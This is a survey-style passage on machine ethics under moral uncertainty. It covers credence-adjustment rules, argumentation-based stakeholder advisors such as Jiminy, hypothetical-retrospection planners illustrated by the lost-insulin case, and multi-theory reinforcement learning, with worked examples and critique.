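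The minimum rule gives odd results when all theories are equally unreliable. If both theories had a reliability of 0.1, the product rule would leave the credences at 0.6 and 0.4, but the minimum rule would make them equal. With initial credences of 0.95 and 0.05 and a reliability of 0.05 for both, the minimum rule would raise the minor theory to 0.5, although nothing in the context favours it. Szabo and Modgil do not claim that people adjust their credences by either rule or that machines ought to.

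### When every theory prefers the losing action

Action-specific credences can violate the weak Pareto principle, which requires the combined ranking to respect a unanimous preference. Suppose theory *u* scores action *a* at 10 and action *b* at 11, and theory *d* scores them at 1 and 2. Both theories prefer *b*. If the initial credences are equal, and *u* is nine times as reliable as *d* for *a* but only one ninth as reliable for *b*, the product rule gives *u* a credence of 0.9 for *a* and 0.1 for *b*. The totals are

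a: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1

b: 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.9

Action *a* wins, although both theories rank it below *b*. With the same credences for both actions, *b* would win by 1 point, whatever those credences were.

Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen with either adjustment rule when the machine maximises expected choiceworthiness. Their proof requires only that the adjustment can produce every possible set of credences, and that the aggregation rule can rank one action above another whenever some theory's score for the first is higher than some theory's score for the second.

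They argue that the result is a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within the parts of a data set reverses in the whole. They illustrate it with admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where men had a higher overall admission rate although women had the higher rate in most of the largest departments. This happened because women had applied more often to departments that admitted few applicants. The example above has the same arithmetic. In admissions terms, one department admits 10 per cent of men and 11 per cent of women, and another admits 1 per cent of men and 2 per cent of women. If 90 per cent of men but only 10 per cent of women apply to the first department, and the rest apply to the second, the overall rates are 9.1 per cent for men and 2.9 per cent for women.

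The comparison with Berkeley explains how the reversal arises, but it does not justify acting on it. The proportions there were facts about where people applied, and the overall rates would have misled anyone who wanted to know whether the departments favoured men. By analogy, the theory-by-theory comparison, which favours *b*, is more trustworthy. Also, if a credence is the probability that a theory is correct, it cannot be 0.9 for one action and 0.1 for the other, because the choice of action does not change which theory is correct.

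A better defence treats theories as measuring instruments. Suppose one thermometer reads 10 degrees in room A and 11 in room B, while another reads 1 and 2. If the first is accurate only in room A and the second only in room B, then room A is about 10 degrees and room B about 2, even though both thermometers show room B as warmer. Reliability that varies by room is a good reason to overrule them. But both thermometers measure temperature, whereas a deontological score is not an estimate of utilitarian value, however accurate it is. If the estimate of how many lives the insulin would save is poor, it calls for a better utilitarian estimate, such as one that weights the outcomes by the chance that the blockade ends soon.

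Szabo and Modgil's own example of the reversal has a similar weakness. It replaces deontology with two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules where they exist and otherwise calculates consequences. This theory has a rule for saving the patient but none for saving the insulin. Only its evaluation of the right room is reliable, and the other three evaluations each have a reliability of 0.1.

| | Left room: credence | Left room: score | Right room: credence | Right room: score |
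|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Total | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories prefer the left room, but the robot goes right because the product rule gives little weight to the theory that scores the right room at 0. The difficulty of calculating the left room's value doesn't affect the result. Both evaluations of that room are equally unreliable, so rescaling cancels the adjustment, and its total would still be 2.2 if both were perfectly reliable. If either set of credences were applied to both rooms, the left room would win by 1 point.

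The violation is therefore an objection to using different credences for different actions, but not to taking context into account. A designer could instead adjust the credences once for the whole decision, for instance by giving each theory its lowest reliability across the available actions. In the last example, both theories would then have a reliability of 0.1, so the credences would stay at 0.6 and 0.4 and the robot would go left.

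This restores the weak Pareto principle but breaks the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose utilitarianism, with a credence of 0.6, scores the left room 1 and the right room 0, while deontology, with a credence of 0.4, scores them 0 and 1. All the evaluations are reliable, so the robot goes left. Now suppose there is also a cellar, which the robot would never enter because both theories score it 0. If the utilitarian evaluation of the cellar has a reliability of only 0.1, the product rule changes the credences for the whole decision to 0.13 for utilitarianism and 0.87 for deontology, and the robot goes right.

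## Settling stakeholder conflicts by argument

Scores and votes record what stakeholders prefer but not why. If a hospital gives "respect refusals" a weight of 0.7, nobody can challenge that number by pointing out that a patient was confused when she refused. In another approach, each stakeholder supplies norms, which are rules about what to do in given circumstances. A program builds arguments from these norms, works out which arguments hold up against the objections, and recommends what those arguments support.

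### Which arguments can stand together

Most of this work relies on abstract argumentation, which the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. It ignores the content of the arguments and considers only which ones attack which, where an attack is a reason to reject another argument. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, works through a graph of four arguments. In the case of the robot whose patient refuses her medicine, they could be:

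- A: The robot should ask her again, because the medicine will help her.
- B: She has refused, and the robot should respect a competent refusal. (Attacks A.)
- C: She seemed confused, so her refusal was not competent. (Attacks B.)
- D: A doctor has just found her thinking clearly and told staff not to ask again today. (Attacks A and C.)

Nothing attacks D, so the program accepts it and rejects A and C. Because C was the only objection to B, the program accepts B too, and the robot leaves the patient alone.

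A set of arguments can stand together if no member attacks another and, whenever an outside argument attacks a member, some member attacks that argument back. A and C do not attack each other, but they fail the second condition because neither attacks D back. B alone also fails it, because B does not attack C back. B and D together meet both conditions.

An extension is a set that meets both conditions and contains every argument it defends. The grounded extension is the smallest such set, and a preferred extension is one that no larger extension contains. Here both consist of B and D. They differ if two arguments attack each other and nothing else attacks either. The grounded extension then contains neither argument, so the program gives no advice, while each argument belongs to a different preferred extension. Programs can use these rival extensions to detect a dilemma. If three arguments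 attack one another in a circle, like the three manoeuvres in a Condorcet cycle, only the empty set meets the conditions, so the program again gives no advice.

### The Jiminy advisor

*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to machines with several stakeholders. The stakeholders cannot answer questions while the machine is deciding, so each has an "avatar", a set of norms prepared in advance. Some norms impose obligations, some grant permissions, and others define what counts as what, for example that a signature counts as agreeing to a contract. Permissions defeat obligations because they serve as exceptions. Facts also defeat obligations, so the machine never concludes that something is true because it ought to be.

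The main example is a smart speaker whose recordings suggest a grave danger to society. The stakeholders are the law, the household and the manufacturer, which is registered in Norway.

| Stakeholder | Fact | What the speaker should do |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The manufacturer made the speaker | Comply with the law |
| Household | The speaker collects data | Protect users' privacy |
| Household | The speaker has found a threat | Report it to the authorities |
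| Manufacturer | The speaker has found a threat | Collect data without users' permission |

Liao and colleagues also list which conclusions conflict. Protecting privacy and complying with the law attack each other, as do protecting privacy and collecting data without permission. Collecting data also attacks complying with the law, and protecting privacy attacks reporting the threat, but neither of these attacks is mutual.

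The advisor first considers each stakeholder separately. The household's argument for privacy defeats its own argument for reporting, so the three stakeholders each recommend a different action: complying with the law, protecting privacy and collecting data. Each recommendation conflicts with the other two, so the advisor classifies the case as a dilemma.

It then puts all the arguments into one graph, which has two preferred extensions. In one, the speaker collects data and reports the threat, because the argument for collecting data defeats the only objection to reporting. In the other, the speaker protects privacy. Complying with the law appears in neither, because the argument for it does not counter the manufacturer's argument.

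If the dilemma remains, the advisor combines the norms themselves, so that one argument can use norms from several stakeholders. The law also has a norm requiring anyone legally doing business in Norway to comply with the GDPR, the European data protection regulation. The manufacturer's norms add that registration in Norway counts as legally doing business there. Together, these norms produce a new argument for complying with the GDPR, which conflicts with collecting data without permission.

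In this case the extra knowledge makes the conflict harder to settle, because there are now three preferred extensions. In a variant of the example, Liao and colleagues replace the GDPR norm with a permission not to protect privacy. The combined argument then defeats both the household's argument for privacy and the manufacturer's argument for collecting data, leaving only the recommendation to comply with the law and report the threat.

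As a last resort, the advisor uses its own rules about which stakeholder takes priority. If a device collects data, the law takes priority over the manufacturer. The law also takes priority over the household if there is a threat; otherwise, the household does. When there is a threat, the attacks on complying with the law fail and one extension remains.

| Stage | Obligations in each extension |
|---|---|
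| Separate stakeholders | Comply with the law / protect privacy / collect data |
| Combined arguments | Collect data and report / protect privacy |
| Combined norms | Comply with the law and the GDPR, and report / collect data and report / protect privacy and comply with the GDPR |
| Priority rules | Comply with the law and the GDPR, and report |

The advisor can also use the graph to explain the decision. If the household asks why the speaker reported the threat instead of protecting their privacy, the advisor can reply that privacy was the only objection to reporting, that the law's argument defeated it, and that the law had priority because of the threat.

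Liao and colleagues prove several properties of the system, including that the facts and obligations within an extension never contradict each other. The speaker and its stakeholders are only an illustration, and the paper reports no working program or user tests. Because the number of candidate extensions can grow exponentially, Liao and colleagues suggest that urgent decisions, such as a self-driving car's, be made by going through the stages until time runs out. Alcaraz has since put a Jiminy-style advisor in charge of a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns from rewards, and tested the combination in simulated taxi environments.

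### Who sets the priorities

The priority rules decide what the speaker does about the threat. If the household took priority over both the law and the manufacturer, the speaker would protect privacy, comply with the GDPR and not report the threat. Liao and colleagues take these rules as given and say that where they come from depends on the field of use. The rules do prevent one kind of abuse. If the law has priority in life-threatening situations, and the household successfully disputes that a situation is life-threatening, the law cannot use its priority to win that dispute.

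The outcome also depends on the list of conflicts. If reporting also attacked privacy, the household's own norms would contain a dilemma, and a rule that put the household first could not resolve it. The list also leads to the odd recommendation that the speaker must comply with the GDPR but not protect privacy, although the GDPR is largely about privacy. The program treats both as mere labels, so it can find only the conflicts that someone has entered.

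Stakeholders may also have reasons to withhold or adjust their norms. Alcaraz notes that a manufacturer may not want to reveal how its product works or what it has agreed with other companies. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019) point out in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, an earlier version of the proposal, that a user who submits norms after seeing everyone else's may have an unfair advantage.

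### Ranking values

A designer can rank the values behind stakeholders' arguments instead of ranking the stakeholders. Trevor Bench-Capon developed value-based argumentation, in which each argument promotes a value and each audience has its own ranking of values. An attack on an argument fails if the audience ranks that argument's value above the attacking argument's value. Two audiences can therefore accept different conclusions from the same arguments, and their rankings show why.

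*Building Jiminy Cricket* uses the example of a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where this is illegal. The law's argument is that the home should alert the police. The family argues against this because the parents should deal with the matter themselves, and the manufacturer argues against it because the company should protect its customers' privacy. The teenager argues that medical use would be legal, but the home has observed that the use is recreational.

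Under Bench-Capon's rule, suppose the law's argument about the police promotes legality, the family's promotes autonomy and the manufacturer's promotes privacy. The home alerts the police only if the audience ranks legality above both other values. If the audience ranks privacy first, legality second and autonomy third, the law's argument defeats the family's, but the manufacturer's defeats the law's. The family's argument therefore survives, even though it promotes the lowest-ranked value. The observation about recreational use defeats the teenager's argument under every ranking, because it is a factual claim and does not depend on values.

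Liao and colleagues use values differently in that paper. Their program first finds the preferred extensions, then chooses between them by the values they promote. One extension supports alerting the police and the other opposes it. Legality comes first in the assumed order and health last. Comparing the highest value in each extension favours alerting the police, while comparing the lowest gives a tie because both extensions include health. Someone must therefore decide how to compare sets of values as well as how to rank them.

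Morgan and Wyner, in *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, examined 57 articles on this type of reasoning. Researchers have applied it to legal cases, privacy in hiring, fairness in water policy and proportionality in military operations. Many encode values as an ordered list, often taken from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, benevolence and power. Many use only some of the ten, which can leave out important relations between them. Some recent systems use all ten and include these relations, so that benevolence counts against power, for example, while conformity and security support each other. The review covers how to implement values after stakeholders have chosen them, but not how to collect the values or settle disputes over their order.

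### A proposal for machine deliberation

*Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (Yaacov, 2025) rejects both fixed rankings and ready-made weights. It argues that several conflicting moral positions can be reasonable in the same case because of the nature of morality, not because of uncertainty about which theory is correct. The proposed system, built on language models, would build a "moral map" of the people and considerations involved, then generate arguments from several moral perspectives and check its own assumptions.

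The system would first look for a solution that meets every claim. If one patient wants a window open for the breeze and another is sensitive to cold, a robot nurse could place a quiet fan beside the first. If no such solution exists, the system would look for a compromise or a way to compensate whoever loses. If that also fails, it would choose the action supported by the strongest reasons, though the losing side might still be due an apology or compensation. A slower system of this kind could also train a faster one for urgent decisions.

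Yaacov objects that a system with weights learned in advance may be wrong about what it is weighing. New facts can change the nature of a case so that those weights no longer apply. This is a good reason to investigate before adding up scores, but weights are still needed. In Yaacov's own system, credences represent the force of each reason, and the system learns how much weight a community gives to different considerations. When no compromise is possible, it must still compare these weights.

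The proposal also sets a universal "moral threshold" that excludes some positions from the debate, such as refusing to sacrifice one person to save a million, which some deontologists would defend. Excluding this position prevents an absolute rule from causing a catastrophe, but it also settles a major moral disagreement before deliberation begins.

Nobody has tested the system. Yaacov describes it as a conceptual blueprint and leaves open how it would determine that its map is complete, or how it would choose between reasons of nearly equal weight. The faster system could not explain its own decisions, so the slower one would reconstruct the reasoning afterwards. This reconstruction would give the slower system's justification for a decision, but not necessarily what caused the faster one to make it.

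### Arguments and weighted sums

Settling conflicts by argument avoids the common-scale problem because an objection can defeat a claim without either having a score. It also lets one stakeholder's knowledge change the result for everyone. Alcaraz points out that if stakeholders judge a case separately and then vote, someone with a highly relevant argument cannot use it to persuade the others.

The number of people behind an argument makes no difference in these graphs. A minority with a good objection can therefore prevail, whereas averaging tends to give it less than its share of influence. But one stakeholder can also create a dilemma by adding a conflicting norm, and the priority rules may then have to settle it. The number of reasons makes no difference either, because an unanswered attack on a conclusion defeats every argument for it. In a weighted sum, many small considerations can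 outweigh a large one.

Jiminy's graph also has no place for degrees of certainty. The speaker either has found a threat or has not. Suppose reporting a real threat is worth 100 points and a false report costs 10 points in lost privacy. If the chance that the threat is real is *p*, the expected value of reporting is

100*p* − 10(1 − *p*)

This sum is positive only if *p* is above about 9 per cent. At 5 per cent it is −4.5, so the speaker should stay silent, and at 50 per cent it is 45, so the speaker should report. Jiminy recommends reporting in both cases if its sensors label the recording a threat, so the designer in effect makes the decision by setting the threshold for that label. The sum makes this choice explicit, but only for stakeholders who accept that danger and privacy can be measured on the same scale.

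One way to combine the two approaches is to turn arguments back into numbers. Alcaraz and others did this in an earlier framework, AJAR, in which a separate judge assesses an agent's conduct for each moral value. Each judge finds the grounded extension and can calculate its score as

arguments in favour / (arguments in favour + arguments against)

With one accepted argument on each side, the score is 0.5. If a programmer splits the favourable argument into two, the score rises to 0.67, although the case for the action is no stronger. The framework then combines the judges' scores with the reward for the agent's ordinary task, which again requires a common scale.

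### Adding probabilities to arguments

Probabilistic argumentation keeps the graph but allows for uncertainty about what it contains. In a common version, each argument has a probability of being present. The program solves the graph for every possible combination of arguments, then adds up the probabilities of the combinations in which it accepts a given argument.

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the patient who refuses her medicine seemed confused (argument C) and an 80 per cent chance that the doctor's report is about her (argument D). If the other two arguments are certain, the program rejects her refusal only when C is present and D is absent. If C and D are independent, the probability of that is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so her refusal stands with a probability of 0.9.

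This corrects the treatment of uncertain facts, but it does not determine whether the robot should tolerate a 10 per cent chance of wrongly accepting the refusal. That depends on how much harm she would suffer without the medicine, and a robot that simply followed the more probable conclusion would ignore that harm.

Neither version of Jiminy assigns probabilities to its arguments, though in 2019 Liao and colleagues listed Bayesian reasoning among the components they planned to add. Hypothetical retrospection, a planning method, instead has the machine argue about each action from the standpoint of its possible outcomes.

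## Planning when outcomes and moral theories are both uncertain

Hypothetical retrospection is a way of judging a risky choice. The decision-maker imagines each course of events the choice might lead to, looks back from the end of it, and asks whether the choice was right given what they knew when they made it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed it in *Hypothetical Retrospection* (2007) as an aid to human deliberation. Computer scientists have since turned it first into a program that can apply several moral theories at once, and then into a planner for sequences of actions.

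### Expected utility and risk

Under expected utility, if every death counts equally, a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people is as bad as killing one person for certain. Hansson objects that this leaves no room for extra caution about catastrophes. Expected utility also ignores who bears the risk and who benefits, so risking a stranger's life to make a fortune counts the same as risking one's own.

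Hansson adds that people rarely defend such calculations after an accident. The company responsible seldom argues that the deaths were an acceptable part of maximising total utility. It usually admits that it should have done more, or blames someone else. Hansson wants a method whose decisions people can still defend when things go wrong.

He accepts expected utility for some purposes. Suppose a country expects 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. If its aim is to reduce deaths, the expected numbers are a good guide, because chance variations largely cancel out over many accidents, unlike in a single decision about a rare disaster.

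### Looking back from each branch

Hansson calls each possible course of events a branch. For every option, the decision-maker looks for the branches in which that option would be hardest to defend. They then judge the decision from the end of each branch, using current values and the information available at the time of the decision. The right option is one that is acceptable from all these viewpoints.

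Being able to defend a decision is different from avoiding regret. A factory owner who installs an expensive fire alarm in a temporary building can defend the purchase even if the alarm never goes off, because it would have saved lives in other possible outcomes. If there is a fire, he may regret not buying sprinklers, but he can still defend his choice because a fire was improbable and the cost of sprinklers would have ruled out other investments.

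Sometimes every option is unacceptable in at least one branch. Hansson then recommends the option *a* that minimises

maxᵥ f(a, v)

where f(a, v) is the degree to which *a* violates moral requirements as seen from viewpoint *v*. The decision-maker thus compares the options at their least defensible. Unlike maximin, this rule takes account of probabilities, because f already reflects how likely each branch seemed at the time.

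The method also draws attention to the people at risk. Hansson holds that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, though strong reasons can override it. On this view, drivers may put pedestrians at risk if both belong to a system of shared risks and benefits that also works to the pedestrians' advantage.

In hypothetical retrospection, a person imagines looking back on a decision from the future but judges it using only present knowledge and values. Hansson argues that this hindsight makes moral reflection more concrete and serious, which can change its result, although he had no data on how people use the method. His reason doesn't apply to a computer, which doesn't take a decision more seriously after imagining its outcome. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) argue in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* that the method is useful in machines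 because it provides both a way to choose an action and an explanation that people can follow.

### One argument for every branch

Their program builds one argument for each branch of each action. The argument claims that the action was acceptable in the original situation and led to this result with this probability. The program then compares the branches of different actions under each moral theory. The argument from branch b₁ of action a₁ attacks the argument from branch b₂ of action a₂ if the answer to both of these critical questions is yes:

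1. Did b₂ violate the theory when b₁ did not?
2. Was a₂ more likely than a₁ to violate it?

Under utilitarianism, the questions are whether b₁ turned out better than b₂ and whether a₁ had the higher expected utility. An attack therefore requires both a worse result and a reason to have expected that result.

The program uses a graph of attacks, taken from abstract argumentation, to score each action. It adds up the probabilities of the action's attacked branches. This total, called the action's non-acceptability, is the probability of ending in a branch where the choice is open to justified reproach. The program picks the action with the lowest total. Unlike abstract argumentation, it does not look for sets of arguments that can be accepted together.

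In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025) give the example of a company that can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50 per cent chance of saving lives. If the beauty product is worth 1 point, a successful drug 100 and a failed one 0, the expected utility is 1 for the beauty product and 50 for the research.

| Branch | Probability | Could the other option have turned out better? | Did it have the higher expected utility? | Open to reproach? |
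|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty product | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Research succeeds | 0.5 | No | No | No |
| Research fails | 0.5 | Yes | No | No |

The beauty product has a non-acceptability of 1 and the research has 0. If the research fails, the company can reply that it took a reasonable risk.

Expected utility gives the same advice because, under utilitarianism, an attack can come only from an action with higher expected utility. The action with the highest expected utility therefore has a non-acceptability of 0, and any action with lower expected utility has at least one branch open to attack. If utilitarianism is the only theory, with a single scale of utility, the program always maximises expected utility. Given a choice between one certain death and a 1 in 1,001 chance of 1,000 deaths, it selects the gamble. Even if the 1,000 people then die, the choice is not open to reproach under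 the program's method. Hansson objected to this type of reasoning.

The 2023 program can sort values into ranked classes instead of measuring them all on a single scale. Any gain in a higher class then outweighs every gain in a lower one. In an example adapted from Hansson's work, someone chooses between an apple and a coin toss for a holiday in Hawaii. If holidays belong to the higher class, nobody has to say how many apples a holiday is worth. But Kolker and colleagues admit that the program would then give up an apple every day for life for a tiny chance of the holiday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the way tiny probabilities can dominate such decisions as a problem for both consequentialists and their opponents.

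### Adding a second theory

The argument graph makes more difference when theories conflict. Kolker and colleagues consider an automated library whose records show that every other student on a course borrowed the same book. A student who has left revision to the night before the test would benefit from knowing this. Recommending the book raises the chance of passing from 0.30 to 0.54, so the library should recommend it if passing is all that matters.

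A rule against misusing the other students' data reverses the result. Recommending the book breaks the rule in every branch, so that action has a non-acceptability of 1. Staying silent is objectionable only if the student fails, which has a probability of 0.70. The library therefore stays silent, and would do so even if the student's life depended on the test, because the program ranks outcomes without measuring how much better one is than another.

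The program also handles dilemmas differently from Hansson. Suppose one action carries a 1 per cent risk of killing someone, and the other avoids that risk but has a 10 per cent chance of breaking a promise. If the duties not to kill and to keep promises rank equally, the actions have non-acceptabilities of 0.01 and 0.10, so the program chooses the one that risks a death. Hansson would compare how hard each action is to defend at its worst, and someone who thinks the death much harder to defend would risk breaking the promise.

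### Planning a sequence of actions

An action may be acceptable only because of what the machine will do next. In an earlier step towards moral planning, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, extended moral judgements from single actions to whole plans. Their approach assumes that each action has a known result. The 2025 planner allows for chance by using a Multi-Moral Markov Decision Process, which consists of:

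- states, actions and the probabilities of moving between states, as in an ordinary Markov decision process
- a starting state and a horizon, which is the number of steps to plan for
- a set of moral considerations
- a set of moral theories, each of which uses one or more of the considerations to decide which arguments attack which
- a ranking of the theories

Moral considerations replace the single reward function. Each is a source of morally relevant information with five parts: a set of possible values, a function that assigns a value to each step, a rule for combining values with probabilities, an order of preference, and a test of whether two values are close enough to count as the same. For utilitarianism, the values are numbers and the rule calculates an expected total. For an absolute ban on theft, the values are "law broken" and "law not broken", and a plan with any chance of theft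 counts as breaking the law.

Stakeholders rank the theories instead of giving credences, and they may rank several equally. If one theory ranks above another, the lower theory cannot be used to attack a plan that the higher one favours. Two theories rank equally if a stakeholder has no preference between them or does not know which should prevail, and arguments from both then count.

### The lost insulin

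Kolker and colleagues apply this to an established case in ethics. Hal has diabetes and has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he has no permission to enter her house and take it. His next delivery is two hours away, and he has a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour that he waits. The possible results of stealing are:

| Result | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
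| Both live | 0.60 | 0 |
| Only Hal dies | 0.15 | −10 |
| Only Carla dies | 0.15 | −10 |
| Both die | 0.10 | −20 |

The expected utility of stealing is 0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.10 × (−20) = −5. If Hal waits through both hours, his chance of survival is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the expected utility is 0.84 × (−10) = −8.4. Waiting an hour and then stealing if he is still alive has an expected utility of 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × (−5) = −8. The paper's comparison leaves out this plan, but including it would not change the recommendations.

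Utilitarianism favours stealing and leads to attacks on the branches in which Hal waits and dies. The duty not to steal favours waiting, and it leads to attacks on every branch in which he steals.

| Ranking | Non-acceptability of waiting | Non-acceptability of stealing | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism first | 0.84 | 0 | Steal |
| Duty first | 0 | 1.0 | Wait |
| Level | 0.84 | 1.0 | Wait |

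The paper's formula multiplies each branch's probability by the number of attacks on it, which would give stealing a score above 1.0, but the worked example counts each attacked branch only once. Both methods lead to the same recommendation.

Ranking the theories equally does not give them equal influence, and in this case it favours the duty not to steal, however much is at stake. Even if stealing were certain to save Hal and could not harm Carla, its non-acceptability would still be 1.0, because every branch would break the law. Waiting would remain at 0.84, so the planner would recommend that Hal accept an 84 per cent risk of death.

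The single utilitarian score also doesn't show who bears the risk, because it counts Carla's death exactly as it counts Hal's. Stealing reduces Hal's chance of dying from 0.84 to 0.25, but gives Carla, who had no part in the decision, a 0.25 chance of dying. On Hansson's account of shared risks, someone would have to explain what she gains from a system that permits this.

### How the planner searches

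With two choices at each of 286 combinations of state and time, there would be about 10⁸⁶ possible plans. The planner narrows these down before it builds any arguments:

1. It starts from the initial state, with an estimate of how well each state can turn out under each moral consideration.
2. It explores the states that promising plans could reach, and uses what it finds to revise the estimates for earlier steps.
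3. It discards a partial plan if another is at least as good on every consideration and better on one.
4. It repeats this until the remaining plans contain no unexplored states and the estimates are stable.
5. It lists the possible histories of each remaining plan, builds the arguments and picks the plan with the lowest non-acceptability.

Discarding plans early can change the recommendation as well as save time. Suppose a rescue robot has three plans and judges them by two equally ranked moral theories, utilitarianism (measured here by the number of people rescued) and a duty not to break into homes.

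| Plan | People rescued | Expected number | Breaks in? | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 or 3, with equal probability | 5 | No | 0.50 |
| B | 7 with probability 0.65, otherwise none | 4.55 | No | 0.35 |
| C | 6 for certain | 6 | Yes | 1.00 |

Plan A is better than plan B under utilitarianism and equally good under the duty. But using the arguments alone would lead the robot to choose B, because B is less likely to end in a branch open to reproach. The planner avoids this defect in the moral test by discarding B at step 3, before the test is applied, and recommends A.

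An extended version of the planner also handles ordinary goals and costs. Kolker and colleagues note that a system managing a company's investments might donate to charity until the company is bankrupt, so they set a budget that limits how much the machine can spend on morality before reaching its goal. The planner discards plans that exceed the budget, chooses those with the lowest non-acceptability, and breaks ties by cost. Unlike an ethically compliant autonomous system, which may have no plan that satisfies its moral principle, this planner returns the least objectionable plan within the budget.

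### A larger test

The experiments used a more detailed version of the insulin case, with 20 steps of ten minutes each. Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying in each step without insulin. He has a 0.2 chance of being arrested on the way to Carla's house. Once inside, he must search for the insulin, and he can leave money to compensate her. Carla has a 0.1 chance of dying in each step without her insulin. Kolker and colleagues split utilitarianism into two theories, one that counts only Hal's welfare and one that counts only Carla's.

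| Theories and ranking | Recommendation | Non-acceptability | Time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hal's welfare and Carla's level | Steal | 0.109 | 44.5 |
| Hal's welfare first | Steal | 0 | 44.0 |
| Carla's welfare first | Wait | 0 | 44.7 |
| Hal's welfare, Carla's welfare and the duty not to steal level | Steal | 0.237 | 59.2 |
| Carla's welfare and the duty level, with the goal of obtaining insulin | Steal | 0 | 58.0 |

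The 0.109 in the first row must come from attacks based on Carla's theory. By Kolker and colleagues' own definition, Hal's theory cannot support an attack on this plan, because no other plan has a better expected result for him. The figure therefore cannot reflect branches in which Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway, as they suggest it probably does. It is close to Carla's chance of dying, which is about 0.11 if a death still counts as −10.

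In the fourth row, the planner can recommend stealing when the duty is level with the other theories, although it recommended waiting in the small case. Waiting now means almost certain death, since Hal's chance of surviving all 20 steps is about one in 90 million. Adding the duty also raises the non-acceptability of stealing by only 0.128, probably because a branch breaks the rule only if Hal takes the insulin, and his chance of surviving even two steps without it is 0.16. The plan to steal therefore seems less objectionable because Hal will probably die before he can carry it out. Someone who thinks the intention to steal is wrong would not count this in the plan's favour.

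The plan in the last row breaks the law but is not open to any objection. Each step costs 1 and the budget is 18.5, so waiting for all 20 steps would exceed the budget. Every plan within the budget involves theft, and the duty gives grounds for attacking a plan only if an alternative does better. Whoever sets the goal and the budget can therefore remove a moral theory's objections without changing its rank. A designer who saw only the score of 0 would not know that this had happened.

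All the configurations ran in 43.6 to 59.2 milliseconds on a 2020 laptop. An earlier version of the paper gives times of 52.1 to 77.0 milliseconds. The problem had only 286 combinations of state and time, and the planner explored 243 to 271 of them, so the search saved little work. The search also relied on estimates the researchers had written for this case. Kolker and colleagues expect the amount of computation to grow exponentially, which limits the method to small problems for now.

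### What the ranking and the mathematics exclude

A ranking avoids the need for a common scale, but it ignores how much is at stake. If utilitarianism ranks first, the duty not to steal matters only when two plans have exactly the same expected utility. If the duty ranks first, Hal must wait no matter how many lives the insulin would save. In the larger test, putting Carla's welfare first means even the slightest extra risk to her outweighs Hal's almost certain death.

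Credences allow the decision to change with the stakes. Suppose a designer has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in the duty, and stealing loses 5 points under the duty on a common scale. In the two-hour case, stealing has a utilitarian advantage of 3.4 points. Weighted by credence, that advantage is 0.6 × 3.4 = 2.04, just above the duty's 0.4 × 5 = 2, so Hal should steal. If the advantage fell to 1 point, he should wait. No strict ranking of the two theories can produce both answers, but the calculation has no basis if the designer cannot defend the figure of 5 points.

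The planner also assumes that moral worth is additive. If one continuation of a plan is better than another, it must remain better whatever happened before. The planner needs this assumption to discard partial plans safely, but some ideas of fairness violate it. If a care robot can visit only one of two lonely patients each afternoon, the fairer choice today depends on whom it visited yesterday. A designer can include past visits in the description of each state, but this adds states, and the method already scales poorly to large problems.

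As a related simplification, the method makes its arguments only in retrospect from the end of each history. Hansson wanted the judgement to cover the process as well as the final result. Kolker and colleagues ask whether a machine may ignore the unhappiness it caused someone if it compensates them by the end, but they leave the question open.

The researchers chose the rankings used in the tests, and no stakeholders took part. Kolker and colleagues say that owners, regulators or affected people should choose the theories and approve the system before anyone uses it, but do not explain how to combine these people's rankings when they disagree. A majority vote on pairs of theories can produce a cycle. Ranking the disputed theories equally can also favour one side. If Hal ranked welfare first and Carla ranked the duty not to steal first, ranking the two equally in the two-hour case would give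 Carla's answer.

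## Reinforcement learning with several moral theories

The planner that Kolker and colleagues built must be given the probability of each result of each action in advance. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns the effects of its actions by trial and error. It receives a numerical reward after each action and learns a policy that maximizes its total reward. Ecoffet and Lehman replaced the single reward with a separate score from each moral theory, and describe their work as the first concrete implementation of moral uncertainty in machine learning. The main difficulty is combining these scores into one choice at every step.

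### From one reward to several

Many agents learn a Q-value for each action, which is the total reward they can expect if they take that action now and follow their policy afterwards. With several theories, each theory *i* has its own Q-value for action *a* in state *s*:

Qᵢ(s, a) = E[Wᵢ(step 1) + γWᵢ(step 2) + γ²Wᵢ(step 3) + …]

Here E is the expected value, Wᵢ is the theory's choiceworthiness score for one step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later steps. Ecoffet and Lehman set γ to 1, so a harm counts the same whenever it happens.

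The later steps follow the agent's actual policy, which is a compromise between the theories. In one of Ecoffet and Lehman's test cases, an agent can stop a runaway trolley by pushing a large man onto the track, but first it has to lie to the guard who protects him. Q-learning, a standard method, does not account for the compromise. It estimates the value of the lie as if utilitarianism would also decide the next step, which makes the utilitarian vote for lying too strong. The agent often breaks a rule by lying but saves nobody, because deontology wins the second vote and the agent does not push. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this "illusion of control" by learning from the action the agent actually takes next.

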